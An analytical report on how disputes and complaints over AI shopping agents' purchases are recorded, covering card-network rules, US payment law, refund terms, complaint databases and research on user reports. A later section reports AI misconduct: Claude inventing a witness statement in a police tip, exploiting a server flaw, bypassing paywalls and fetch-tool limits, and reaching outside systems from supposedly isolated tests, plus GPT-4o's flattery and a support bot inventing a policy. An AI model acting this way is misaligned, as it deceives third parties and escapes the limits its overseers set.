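Visa published its framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering such payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that reflect it, and keep records of both the authorization and the transaction. FBT Gibbons adds that the rules require identity verification and the use of a token supplied by Visa's system.

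The rules also make the cardholder responsible for what the agent does "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". That wording comes from *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter by TinyFish, a company that builds web agents. The newsletter quotes the clause without the surrounding text. According to TinyFish, the cardholder must acknowledge this responsibility, and order confirmations must remain available for 120 days. The usual period for filing a dispute is also 120 days, but a case that goes to arbitration could continue after that.

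Read literally, the clause would rule out a fraud claim over an agent's mistake, because the agent's purchase would count as the cardholder's own. The journalist, for example, would be treated as having bought the eggs. But Evidora reports that Visa has publicly confirmed that its zero-liability guarantee, which protects cardholders from unauthorized charges, applies to purchases that agents initiate. The two statements are compatible if the guarantee covers thieves and hijacked agents while the cardholder is responsible for an agent's ordinary mistakes. Evidora seems to read the guarantee more broadly, and merchants and banks could have long disputes over purchases covered under one reading but not the other. The clause is the better guide to the filter and ticket cases because it deals directly with the agent's actions, but a short quotation is weak evidence of how Visa would rule.

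Neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guide had a code for agent errors in mid-2026, according to TinyFish. A second issue of its newsletter, *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, found none in Mastercard's May 2026 guide and reported that cardholders' denials of online purchases still fell under Visa's usual fraud condition. Dispute files had no field for what the user told the agent to do and no category of evidence for how the agent interpreted it.

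PPC Land's *Visa builds payment infrastructure for AI agents to shop on your behalf* reports that Visa is developing dispute, chargeback and fraud rules specifically for agents, partly because banks expect calls from customers who say the agent misunderstood them. A code for "agent departed from instruction" would help researchers a great deal, but the issuer would still choose which code to apply. If the new code offered cardholders a better chance of a refund than the existing ones, people who simply regretted a purchase would start to use it too.

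### How a purchase shows that an agent made it

Card networks have begun to mark some payments made by agents, which could let researchers find disputed agent purchases without a new reason code.

The payment token can mark a purchase as an agent's. Visa binds its tokens for agents to the user's device and has the user approve instructions with a passkey, a login method that typically relies on a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. According to Visa's developer page, the system then checks the agent's request for payment details against the user's authenticated instructions, and the merchant's request for money against what the agent asked for. Mastercard has its own "agentic tokens", which CardRates describes as a way to track and authenticate agents' purchases. But FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, so the tokens are part of a product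 that companies can adopt, not part of the general rules.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, identifies the agent to the merchant. FBT Gibbons describes three parts, which the agent presents during the purchase:

- a signature proving that the network has approved the agent
- an identity record that links the agent to an existing customer profile
- a signed fingerprint of the payment details, which would reveal any later change to them

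According to FBT Gibbons, the protocol rejects a purchase that exceeds the user's limits before the payment goes through, and this leaves a record that the merchant can use as evidence. The attempted purchase is a fairly clear instance of agent misbehavior, but it can't lead to a chargeback because nobody paid. Counting these attempts would require the protocol's logs.

The system is in use on a small scale. In July 2026 Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe, each linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. TinyFish counted more than 30 issuers and four merchants, which sold travel, clothing, software and building supplies, among other things. If the issuers keep the link, they could match the instruction to any later dispute. Visa leaves proprietary and security details out of its public rulebook, so the network may also hold markers unknown to outsiders.

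All this depends on the agent using the approved route, but an agent can also enter its user's card number on a shop's website. The shop then sends the bank an ordinary online payment. Card networks distinguish payments that the cardholder initiates from those that a merchant initiates later under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription renewal. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's payment fits neither type, because the cardholder may be asleep and the merchant may never have dealt with her before. In practice, the shop has no reason to label the payment as anything but the cardholder's own.

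Security checks catch some of these agents. With 3-D Secure, a system for verifying online card payments, the issuer can examine up to 150 details of a purchase, including the device and the way the buyer types. An agent running in a data center can look suspicious enough that the issuer asks for a code sent by text message. FBT Gibbons argues that the purchase then fails because the agent can't receive the code. But many shops, particularly in the United States, don't run this check on every order, and an agent that uses the customer's own browser looks much more like the customer, so the unmarked purchases that succeed will tend to be those that look most like a person's.

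JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest US card issuers, has tried to stop such purchases altogether. It blocks agents that shop with a card number the customer has given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. A month earlier, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had said that the bank was stopping outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them because of security risks (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). That measure is separate from the card block, which is the only one of the two that bears directly on disputes over purchases.

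Comparing banks under these conditions would be misleading. JPMorgan might record fewer agent disputes than Citigroup because it blocked agents, even if both banks' customers used equally careless ones. A block works only on agents that the bank recognizes. JPMorgan's remaining disputes would come from approved routes and from agents that passed for people, and the bank would have no label for the second group.

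Stripe processes agents' purchases with a single-use virtual card. Merchants told the Journal that the card counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. A search of consumer card payments at those merchants could therefore miss purchases that consumers' agents made.

### Credit cards, debit cards and US law

US law gives cardholders grounds for a dispute that are separate from the networks' rules. These grounds differ between credit and debit cards, so the same agent error can lead to a formal investigation for one user and a refusal for another.

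Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a charge is authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin argues that this may include charges by an agent that went beyond what its user actually permitted. But a cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. She generally has 60 days after the first statement showing the charge to notify the issuer, which must then investigate. If the issuer upholds the claim, it credits her account and in practice passes the loss to the merchant.

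The buyer of the wrong filter could argue that it was "not delivered as agreed", but the argument is weak because the merchant agreed to deliver the filter that the agent ordered, and did so. She has a better case if she refuses the parcel or sends it back promptly, because the rule does not cover complaints about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted.

Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which limits consumers' liability for unauthorized electronic transfers but has no equivalent ground for disputing goods that were not as agreed. Goodwin reads the rule to mean that a consumer who gives an agent her payment credentials has presumptively authorized what it buys, even if it exceeds her instructions, unless she has told the bank that she withdrew permission. FBT Gibbons reaches much the same conclusion, using the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice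 the price. The firm considers this a gap that no regulator has addressed.

The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade association for banks, is a little less certain. Its white paper *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), based on a two-day meeting with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, says the usual limit on liability "may not apply" when agents are involved. Banks would benefit if the limit did not apply, since they would otherwise have to cover many of these losses. The association's caution despite this interest suggests that Goodwin may be too confident in calling the question largely settled, although both law firms and the association lean the same way.

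The association notes that the card networks have voluntarily added protections for debit cardholders beyond those the law requires, including chargeback rights, so a debit cardholder with a useless ticket can still ask her bank to file under 13.7 or 4853. But she depends on the network's rules and the bank's willingness to use them, while a credit cardholder can also invoke a legal duty to investigate. Disputes over agents' mistakes should therefore come disproportionately from credit cards, even if people let agents use both kinds of card equally.

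### Terms of service that turn errors away

Companies can also discourage these claims through their terms. Wells Fargo now tells customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Such a notice doesn't remove customers' legal rights, but those who read it may not bother to call the bank about a wrong filter.

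The clearest example is Link, a digital wallet owned by the payment company Stripe. Users can connect an agent to Link and have it buy things. Link tells users to contact the merchant first. If the merchant doesn't help, Link may refund up to $500 per purchase for requests made within 120 days. It accepts claims about double charges, fraud, charges after the user disconnected the agent, and purchases that went through without the user's biometric approval.

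Link will not review requests about purchases that the user did not intend, "including when the agent selects a different product, merchant, or option", and directs those users to the agent's platform. This exclusion covers the wrong filter, the non-refundable ticket and most other departures from an instruction. American Express's planned protection for agent errors would pay for some of the cases that Link excludes.

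Link collects evidence only for the refund claims it is willing to consider, so its files could include a conversation about a duplicate charge but nothing about an agent that bought the wrong thing. Link would otherwise be a promising source. Its activity page marks purchases made by agents, and it asks people who want a refund to send receipts and any chat logs or screenshots of their conversation with the agent, which might contain the original instruction.

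Some of Link's accepted claims would still be useful. Link can confirm from its logs that a purchase exceeded the user's permission, either because it lacked the required biometric approval or because it came after the user disconnected the agent. The cause could as easily be a fault in Link's software as the agent's behavior, so a researcher would have to look at both.

Users who follow Link's advice complain to the agent's provider, but they keep the right to dispute the charge with their bank. The bank would then choose between the "fraud" and "not as described" codes for a purchase that Link has already classed, in its own terms, as an agent's error.

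An agent could avoid the card system by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value usually follows the dollar. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent receive a website's payment request and settle it at once without a human. These payments carry no right to a chargeback, and the firm argues that Regulation E doesn't protect them either. The Consumer Bankers Association expects that agents looking for lower prices may choose such routes because merchants would save on card fees. A user whose agent bought the wrong filter this way could ask the merchant for a refund or complain to the provider or a public agency, but no bank would open a dispute file.

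## What have complaints revealed about AI systems so far?

In a written complaint, people can describe in their own words what an agent did, which a dispute code doesn't record. Consumers have complained publicly about banks, companies and chatbots for years, and some of these complaints have exposed serious faults in AI products. Public complaints contain much less about agents, partly because few people let agents buy things before late 2026.

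### Two government complaint files

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that oversees banks and lenders, publishes a database of several million complaints about financial companies. Each record gives the date, the product, the issue, the company, the consumer's state and how the company responded. Some records include the consumer's description of the problem, which the bureau publishes only with their consent and after removing personal details.

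The CFPB's complaint database has no field for an AI system or its version. Suppose an agent buys a water filter that doesn't fit, the buyer's bank refuses to help, and she complains to the CFPB. The record would probably list the product as a credit card, the issue as a problem with a purchase on her statement, and the company as her bank. The agent would appear only if she mentioned it in her written description and agreed to publication. A researcher could search these descriptions for "ChatGPT" or "AI agent", but the results would include complaints about banks' own chatbots. Nobody appears to have published a count of complaints about agents. The supply of new records is also uncertain because the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff in 2025.

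The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, collects millions of reports a year about fraud and other business practices. It shares individual reports with law enforcement agencies but publishes only totals, so outsiders usually have to request the text under freedom of information law. Wired requested complaints this way in 2025 and received 200 that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were about ordinary problems, such as difficulty cancelling a subscription, but a handful alleged that the chatbot had contributed to delusions or paranoia. Consumers supplied the name ChatGPT themselves, and the records identify the model only if a consumer happened to know it.

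Two hundred complaints in almost three years is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so people with a grievance against a chatbot evidently don't think of the FTC first.

### Can the text show whether a complaint is justified?

Researchers have tried to sort CFPB complaints automatically. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints*, used 2,849 complaints about Bank of America's credit and prepaid cards, submitted between December 2011 and June 2023. They kept only complaints that mentioned a single sum of money, up to $10,000. They counted a complaint as having merit if the bank closed it with some form of relief, which it did in 1,051 cases.

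The team turned each complaint into a list of word frequencies, giving more weight to words that were rare in the other complaints. They trained five kinds of classifier on about 60% of the complaints and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 500 random splits. The most accurate classifier was right 67% of the time. But the bank had refused relief in 63% of the cases, so a program that always predicted "no merit" would have been almost as accurate. The same classifier identified only 15% of the complaints that had won relief. A neural network identified 36%, but its overall accuracy was only 58%.

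Giving more weight to strongly negative words made the classifiers less accurate. The team then used the sum of money, the length of the text and its emotional tone to look for systematic patterns of unjustified complaints among those a classifier had accepted. By this test, the classifiers that gave these words more weight accepted fewer unjustified complaints. They also accepted fewer complaints overall, which may explain part of the difference.

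Gao and colleagues suggest that a complaint's text predicts the outcome poorly because consumers write the complaints and specialists at the bank decide them. The bank can look up the account, and the consumer may have left out the fact that decides the case. Current language models would capture the meaning of complaints far better than word counts do, but they couldn't recover a missing fact either. When an agent made the purchase, the missing fact would often be the original instruction to the agent.

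The label is also doubtful because the bank decided which complaints had merit, and the team notes that companies are sometimes reluctant to grant relief. A classifier trained on these decisions learns to predict which complaints a bank tends to grant relief for, and these may not be the ones where something went wrong.

### Complaints about AI without a fault

People may also complain more simply because a company uses AI. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints*, Ma and Deng (2026) studied 379 large US companies from 2009 to 2021. They used patents to measure AI innovation and the number of consumer controversies in a commercial database to measure complaints. After they controlled for company size, market value and other factors, a one-unit increase in their patent measure was associated with about 73% more controversies the following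 year.

This is weak evidence about faulty AI. A company can hold patents on image analysis without its customers ever interacting with AI, and the controversies could be about anything the company sells. Most companies had no controversies in a typical year.

Ma and Deng also analyzed about two million posts and comments from 2023 on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Those expressing more fear, anger, disgust or disapproval were more likely to be complaints. But Ma and Deng identified complaints with a word list that included "angry", "furious" and "scared", so the two measures were bound to overlap.

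Ma and Deng's experiments are more relevant to agents. Some participants read that a company was investing more in AI, then all participants rated their emotions and how likely they were to complain. They report that reading about AI investment increased feelings of threat, and with them the intention to complain, even though participants had not experienced any fault. If real customers react the same way, complaints about a shop could rise after it announces an AI agent, even if the agent works well.

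The study also reports a stronger effect for AI in products than for AI in internal processes. This result is hard to trust because the paper seems to swap the two categories. It describes patent claims about a "device" as process innovation and claims about a "method" as product innovation, and the experiment's texts have the same reversal. Unless these are slips in the write-up, the stronger effect should be for AI in internal processes.

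### Incident databases built from news

AI incident databases collect events that reached the news. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar monitor that gathers AI-related headlines from around the world. Records in such databases usually name the company and often the product, but they tend to include its version only if a journalist reported it.

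Some records describe misuse of an AI system rather than a malfunction. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software, which was a problem whether or not the software identified people correctly. The closest thing to a count of agent failures is the Carnegie Mellon collection of 695 incidents, which came from databases like these and does not count complaints.

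An agent's purchase of the wrong water filter would almost never make the news. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database underrepresents minor events and overrepresents prominent ones. The database can also be slow. For 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, the report came an average of 170 days after the event. After a delay that long, an agent's provider might have replaced the model.

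The databases do contain some information about who discovers faults. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams and other deliberate misuse. The organizations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456.

A company that catches a fault early can fix it without telling anyone, leaving no news story or record, so the 95% figure can't be read as the share of all AI faults that outsiders find. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this. The figure does suggest that companies are rarely the first to notice the faults that become public scandals.

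### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful study of what users report about an AI product. It uses 137,154 Reddit posts by 89,346 people from December 2022 to November 2025, excluding deleted posts, very short ones and those with fewer than two comments. Because everyone on the forum is discussing the same product, the AI system is usually clear. Posts need not mention the version, however, so the study compares their timing with the dates of twelve major model releases.

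Instead of choosing themes in advance, the researchers extracted 128 from the posts with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that finds recurring features in data. They removed themes that were generic, rare, or about images or product releases, which left 86. A language model then marked which posts contained each theme, and the researchers tested whether the theme became more or less common after a release.

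Posts about everyday use became less common as ChatGPT grew familiar. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT or for other guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share reporting that it did not work as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People need some experience with a product to tell when it is misbehaving, so many early complaints about shopping agents may come from users who are still learning what agents do.

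The main finding is that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both began to rise around the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. There were 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about attachment, but only 364 about both.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether anyone could have spotted the trend at the time. They built a monitor that went through the posts in order, using only those available by each day. It compared the frequency of a chosen theme with its earlier level and raised an alert when the evidence showed growth of more than 5%. However long the monitor runs, the statistical test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alert below a set limit, which was 10% here. The earliest alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

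The researchers already knew that therapy had grown as a theme when they chose to watch it. Gratitude toward ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and it isn't clear that anyone would have investigated. The monitor also depended on the themes it had learned. A version that used only themes from the first 16 weeks of posts never raised an alert about therapy.

An alert shows that people are posting more about a topic, but what they describe may not be harmful. For example, a fifth of the therapy posts that weren't also about attachment were personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact.

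Dai and colleagues note that Reddit users are younger, whiter, more educated and more often male than the general population. They also note that OpenAI released several features around the same time as GPT-4o, and they make no formal claim that the model caused the trend. Without OpenAI's usage data, they cannot show how many people used ChatGPT for therapy.

More than a quarter of the posts from the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 complained about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 30% of these complaints involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT, yet an earlier study using OpenAI's data had found that less than 2% of messages concerned companionship and social or emotional issues. Dai and colleagues take the gap as evidence of how much this use mattered to people. It also means that how often people post about something is not a reliable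 measure of how often it happens.

### Two faults that users exposed

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o without much publicity, and users soon complained online. Some just found it annoying, but others showed that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week after its release.

The fault is known as sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Dai and colleagues explain in their paper on individual reporting that it was well suited to public complaint because it seemed to affect everyone, and people could easily reproduce it and post funny or alarming screenshots. Some users wrote extreme prompts to see how far the model would go. OpenAI could see many people describing the same problem. A fault that affected only a few users, or that produced dull screenshots, might not have attracted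 enough attention.

OpenAI's explanation, however, suggests that user feedback can also miss or worsen such a problem. The company said that its tests before release had not caught the model's flattery and that users who tried the update early had seemed to like it. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the model more flattering. A person may well approve of a single flattering answer, but the fault became obvious when people compared many answers or saw the model praise a dangerous idea.

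The other case, from the same month, involved the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Cursor was logging some users out when they switched computers. One wrote to customer support, and an AI bot that signed its messages "Sam" answered that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Users shared the answer on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder of the company apologized and said that a technical fault had caused the logouts and that the company would label AI replies in its support emails.

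Cursor's bot only answered a question, so it was not acting as an agent, but an agent could invent a merchant's policy in the same way. Cursor's users discovered that the rule was false because many of them worked on several computers and cared about it, and because they could ask the company in public. A customer told an invented rule about returning one particular filter would probably have believed it and kept the filter.

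### A false tip that nobody reported

Complaints did not help reveal a fault that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. On 18 July, during an automated test, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a Philadelphia police website. The test required the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

The test's instructions told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. Whether sending a form broke the instructions is debatable, but the testers clearly did not want Claude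 to invent a witness statement in a murder case.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

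Hardly anyone could have complained. The test had no ordinary user to be disappointed by the result. The police were the injured party, but to them the tip was one more piece of spam, and nothing showed that an AI model had written it. Even an officer who had read it would probably have blamed a prankster or a mistaken witness.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. It still switched off live internet access for all its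 internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described a more serious problem. Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic came across that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models.

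Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Searching logs can find faults nobody has reported, but only if the company looks in the right files and knows what signs to look for. The company also has to choose to publish what it finds.

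### What users notice

Users notice a fault when they see its result and have something to compare it with. The buyer of a water filter can see that it doesn't fit, and the journalist whose agent bought eggs could see a charge he hadn't expected. Cursor's users knew they had previously been able to work on several computers. Records of agent purchases should therefore contain many wrong items, unexpected charges and duplicate orders.

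Users are much less likely to notice a false statement when they have no reason to check it, such as an agent's assurance that a ticket is refundable. They may also fail to notice a fault that pleases them, as some did with GPT-4o's flattery. An agent that always praised its users' choices might receive fewer complaints than one that warned them about bad purchases.

Some faults only become visible when many users' experiences are compared. If an agent chose a slightly more expensive shop in six purchases out of ten, each customer would still see a normal order. Reddit users could compare their experiences with GPT-4o because they were all posting about them, but few people post about an ordinary grocery order.

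When an agent harms someone else, its user may benefit. For example, an agent might falsely tell a museum that its user is a student and buy her a discounted ticket. She has no reason to dispute the charge, and the museum may not know about the lie. Claude's attempts to reach data without paying the fee were similar, since the data's owner would have borne the loss. Any complaint would have to come from the owner, who would first have to find out that an AI agent was responsible.

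## Who complains, who stays silent, and who complains without cause?

Users complain about an agent's mistake only if they notice it, blame the agent, think complaining is worth the trouble, know where to go and meet the conditions for filing. Most affected users probably never complain. Nobody appears to have measured this for shopping agents, so the closest evidence comes from victims of consumer fraud. Their complaint rates are only a rough guide, because they may be angrier than someone whose agent bought the wrong item, but they may also be more embarrassed.

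### How many people complain, and to whom

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses surveys the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45% of cases, a share that hardly changed between surveys. About 30% complained to the seller or manufacturer and 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider. Fewer than 3% complained to a government body, mostly the local police or a local consumer office. The FTC estimated from the 2017 survey that about 40 million US adults had been victims, so a great many victims do not appear in government complaint files.

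Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. When a company billed people for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% of them complained, as did 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived. Fewer than 20% of people who bought a fraudulent computer repair complained, probably because few customers can tell whether a technician fixed anything, while anyone can see an unexpected charge or a missing parcel. Complaints about agents are probably skewed toward visible errors in the same way.

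Users who notice a problem may not blame the agent. The buyer of the wrong filter sees the merchant's name on the parcel and her card statement, so she may return the filter to the merchant, whose file will record only that it didn't fit. People also report problems that never happened. Mastercard's *What is first-party fraud, and why is it so hard to tackle?* (2024) reports that 48% of consumers have disputed at least one charge that they later realized was legitimate. Some hadn't recognized the merchant's name, and others hadn't known that someone in their household had made the purchase. A user whose agent had standing permission to buy things would have more charges that she could forget she had authorized.

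Cardholders now seem more likely to go to the bank than Anderson's figures suggest. Javelin reports in a white paper for Mastercard that 38% of consumers disputed at least one transaction in the past year, and that most went to the bank without contacting the merchant. Anderson counted all fraud victims, including those who did nothing, which explains part of the difference. The "click here to dispute" buttons in banking apps may also have shifted complaints toward banks since 2017.

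Americans filed 158 million card disputes in 2025, according to *Bloomberg calls chargebacks "friendly fraud"* (Toohey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 114,100 credit card complaints that year, or roughly one for every 1,400 disputes. The comparison is loose because the dispute count includes debit cards, and the most common credit card complaint was about a credit report or score. Even so, bank files should contain far more cases of agent error than any public database.

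The sum at stake also affects whether people complain. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018) studied nine FTC cases in which the companies' own customer databases showed how many people the companies had harmed. Raval compared these numbers with complaints in a network that draws on government agencies and Better Business Bureaus, private organizations that handle consumer complaints.

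| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | 12,311,307 | $40 to $90 | 0.35 |
| Payday loan applications (Ideal) | 2,010,169 | $30 to $40 | 0.70 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| Computer security scans | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Payday loan applications (Platinum) | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
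| Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600 to $8,000 | 28.8 |
| Money transfers to impostors | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

Fewer than eight victims in a thousand complained in the cases with average losses of about $110 or less. The size of the loss isn't the only factor, since people who lost $500 to impostors complained almost four times as often as those who lost $2,200 in the AdvStrategy case. But the average US chargeback is also about $110, so many agent errors would involve sums that very few people report to an agency. Disputing a charge with a bank takes less effort, so more people should do it.

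Doubt about the outcome can also deter people from complaining. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, warns that legal protections are unclear when an agent makes a mistaken purchase, which is unlikely to encourage anyone to pursue a small claim.

The recipient of a complaint may refuse to accept it. Link, for example, refuses refund requests from users whose agents chose the wrong product. In February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of warnings to its complaint form, telling people to take credit reporting problems to the credit reporting company first and wait 45 days. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, objects that no law requires this and that the pages will deter people with good complaints. Its *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) adds that the notices are not limited to complaints about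 credit reporting errors.

The CFPB also requires a verified email address and mobile number for new accounts, and it tells third parties to disclose their involvement. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) interprets the bureau's plans as an effort to steer consumers away from intermediaries. It isn't clear how the bureau would treat an AI agent that filed a complaint for its user.

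### Whose complaints are missing

Anderson found that more educated victims were more likely to complain and that Latinos were less likely to, although the differences among ethnic groups as a whole were not statistically significant. Age made no significant difference.

Raval found larger differences between neighborhoods. The number of complaints per victim falls by 61% as the share of Black residents in a ZIP code rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. These figures compare ZIP codes, so they do not show which residents stayed silent.

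Raval favors a general lack of social trust as the explanation for the gap, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence against two alternatives. If people in these areas didn't know where to complain, the gap should be smaller when victims lose thousands of dollars and have good reason to find out, but Raval found a gap in those cases too. Distrust of government doesn't explain the gap well either, because complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed the same pattern.

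Earlier studies disagreed about how income and age affect complaining. Raval points out that they usually had no count of victims, so they could not distinguish a neighborhood with few problems from one whose residents rarely complained. In US surveys from 2015 and 2022, about a third of respondents said they would report a bad shopping experience in a customer survey, and demographic traits did little to predict who would, according to *Consumer Response to Negative Shopping Experiences*. These answers may not show who actually complains, because people may act differently than they predict after losing money.

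In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior*, an earlier version of the study, Raval found that complaints to the CFPB and to the FTC followed different patterns across neighborhoods. In 2025 the CFPB received the most complaints per resident from Georgia, followed by Florida and Mississippi, and the fewest from Vermont.

These gaps matter if agents make more mistakes for some groups than others. For example, an agent might more often misunderstand people who write in a second language. If those users also complained less, their problems would look rarer than they are. Raval proposes giving more weight to complaints from areas that underreport, but that requires knowing how much they underreport.

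### How many disputes are false?

First-party misuse occurs when a cardholder disputes a purchase she made or authorized. Estimates of its share of chargebacks range from 14% to 75%.

The high figure, 75%, comes from Chargebacks911, which helps merchants fight disputes and so benefits when they worry about false ones. Its report attributes the figure to Visa data, according to the Herald & Review. The low figure, 14%, comes from issuers. Mattei and van Wezel (2025) asked 18 financial institutions for the share in *When Customers Become Fraudsters*, a report by the research firm Datos Insights. Merchants put it at 21%. Visa publishes the Datos report on its website and sells services to prevent such disputes, so this source also has some interest in a high number.

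Issuers seem less likely than merchants to exaggerate first-party misuse, since a false dispute means they wrongly believed their own customer. But they may miss some cases because merchants hold much of the evidence. Datos expected 30.6 million cases of first-party misuse worldwide in 2025, about 12% of the 261 million chargebacks Mastercard estimates for that year. In an article, Mastercard puts the share at about one in five disputes. A share between a tenth and a fifth is therefore better supported than three quarters.

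Much of the disagreement may come from definitions. Datos defines first-party misuse as disputing a purchase the cardholder knows she authorized. The Chargebacks911 and Mastercard figures also include honest mistakes, such as failing to recognize a shop's name. Definitions may also explain why Datos put losses from first-party misuse at only $3.9 billion in 2025 after estimating $15 billion for "fraudulent" chargebacks in its study for Mastercard. The larger sum may include purchases with stolen cards.

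Some consumers admit to misusing disputes. In a Datos survey of more than 2,200 people, roughly 10% in the United States and Britain and 16% in Singapore said they had disputed a charge because they could not pay it or did not want to. Another 12% of Americans said they had disputed a charge by mistake. These are shares of people who had ever done so, not shares of disputes, and someone who did it once may also have filed many honest disputes. Datos expects the true numbers to be higher because some respondents will have lied.

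Michael Greenwood of Juniper Research told Bloomberg that outright theft explains only a small part of the recent rise in disputes. According to Toohey, Greenwood attributes more of it to confusion and a growing willingness to dispute charges people know are real. Toohey also quotes Reddit users who object to the phrase "friendly fraud". One received a damaged sofa, then a replacement that didn't match, and after a year of delay he disputed the charge and ended up with a free sofa. A merchant could count this as misuse, even though the dispute began with a real fault.

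### "My agent bought it, not me"

Agents give cardholders a new explanation for a charge they don't want to pay. In February 2026, Chargebacks911 warned of disputes in which nobody stole the card, the merchant made no mistake and the agent did as instructed, but the customer still says "I didn't want that". Its examples in ChannelX's *I didn’t buy that, my AI did* include an agent that renews a subscription or chooses a cheaper brand. The warning is a prediction, since the company gave no count of actual cases, and the company would profit if merchants believed it. Chargebacks911 describes the agent as having followed instructions, so a researcher shouldn't label such a case as misbehavior.

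The excuse is hard to disprove because part of it is true. A matching device and delivery address can help a bank reject a false claim of theft, but they don't show whether the customer asked her agent for a coat. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes bankers discussing this problem at an industry conference. An intent record would settle the dispute if she had signed an authorization for that coat, but not if she had signed only a $200 spending limit for clothing.

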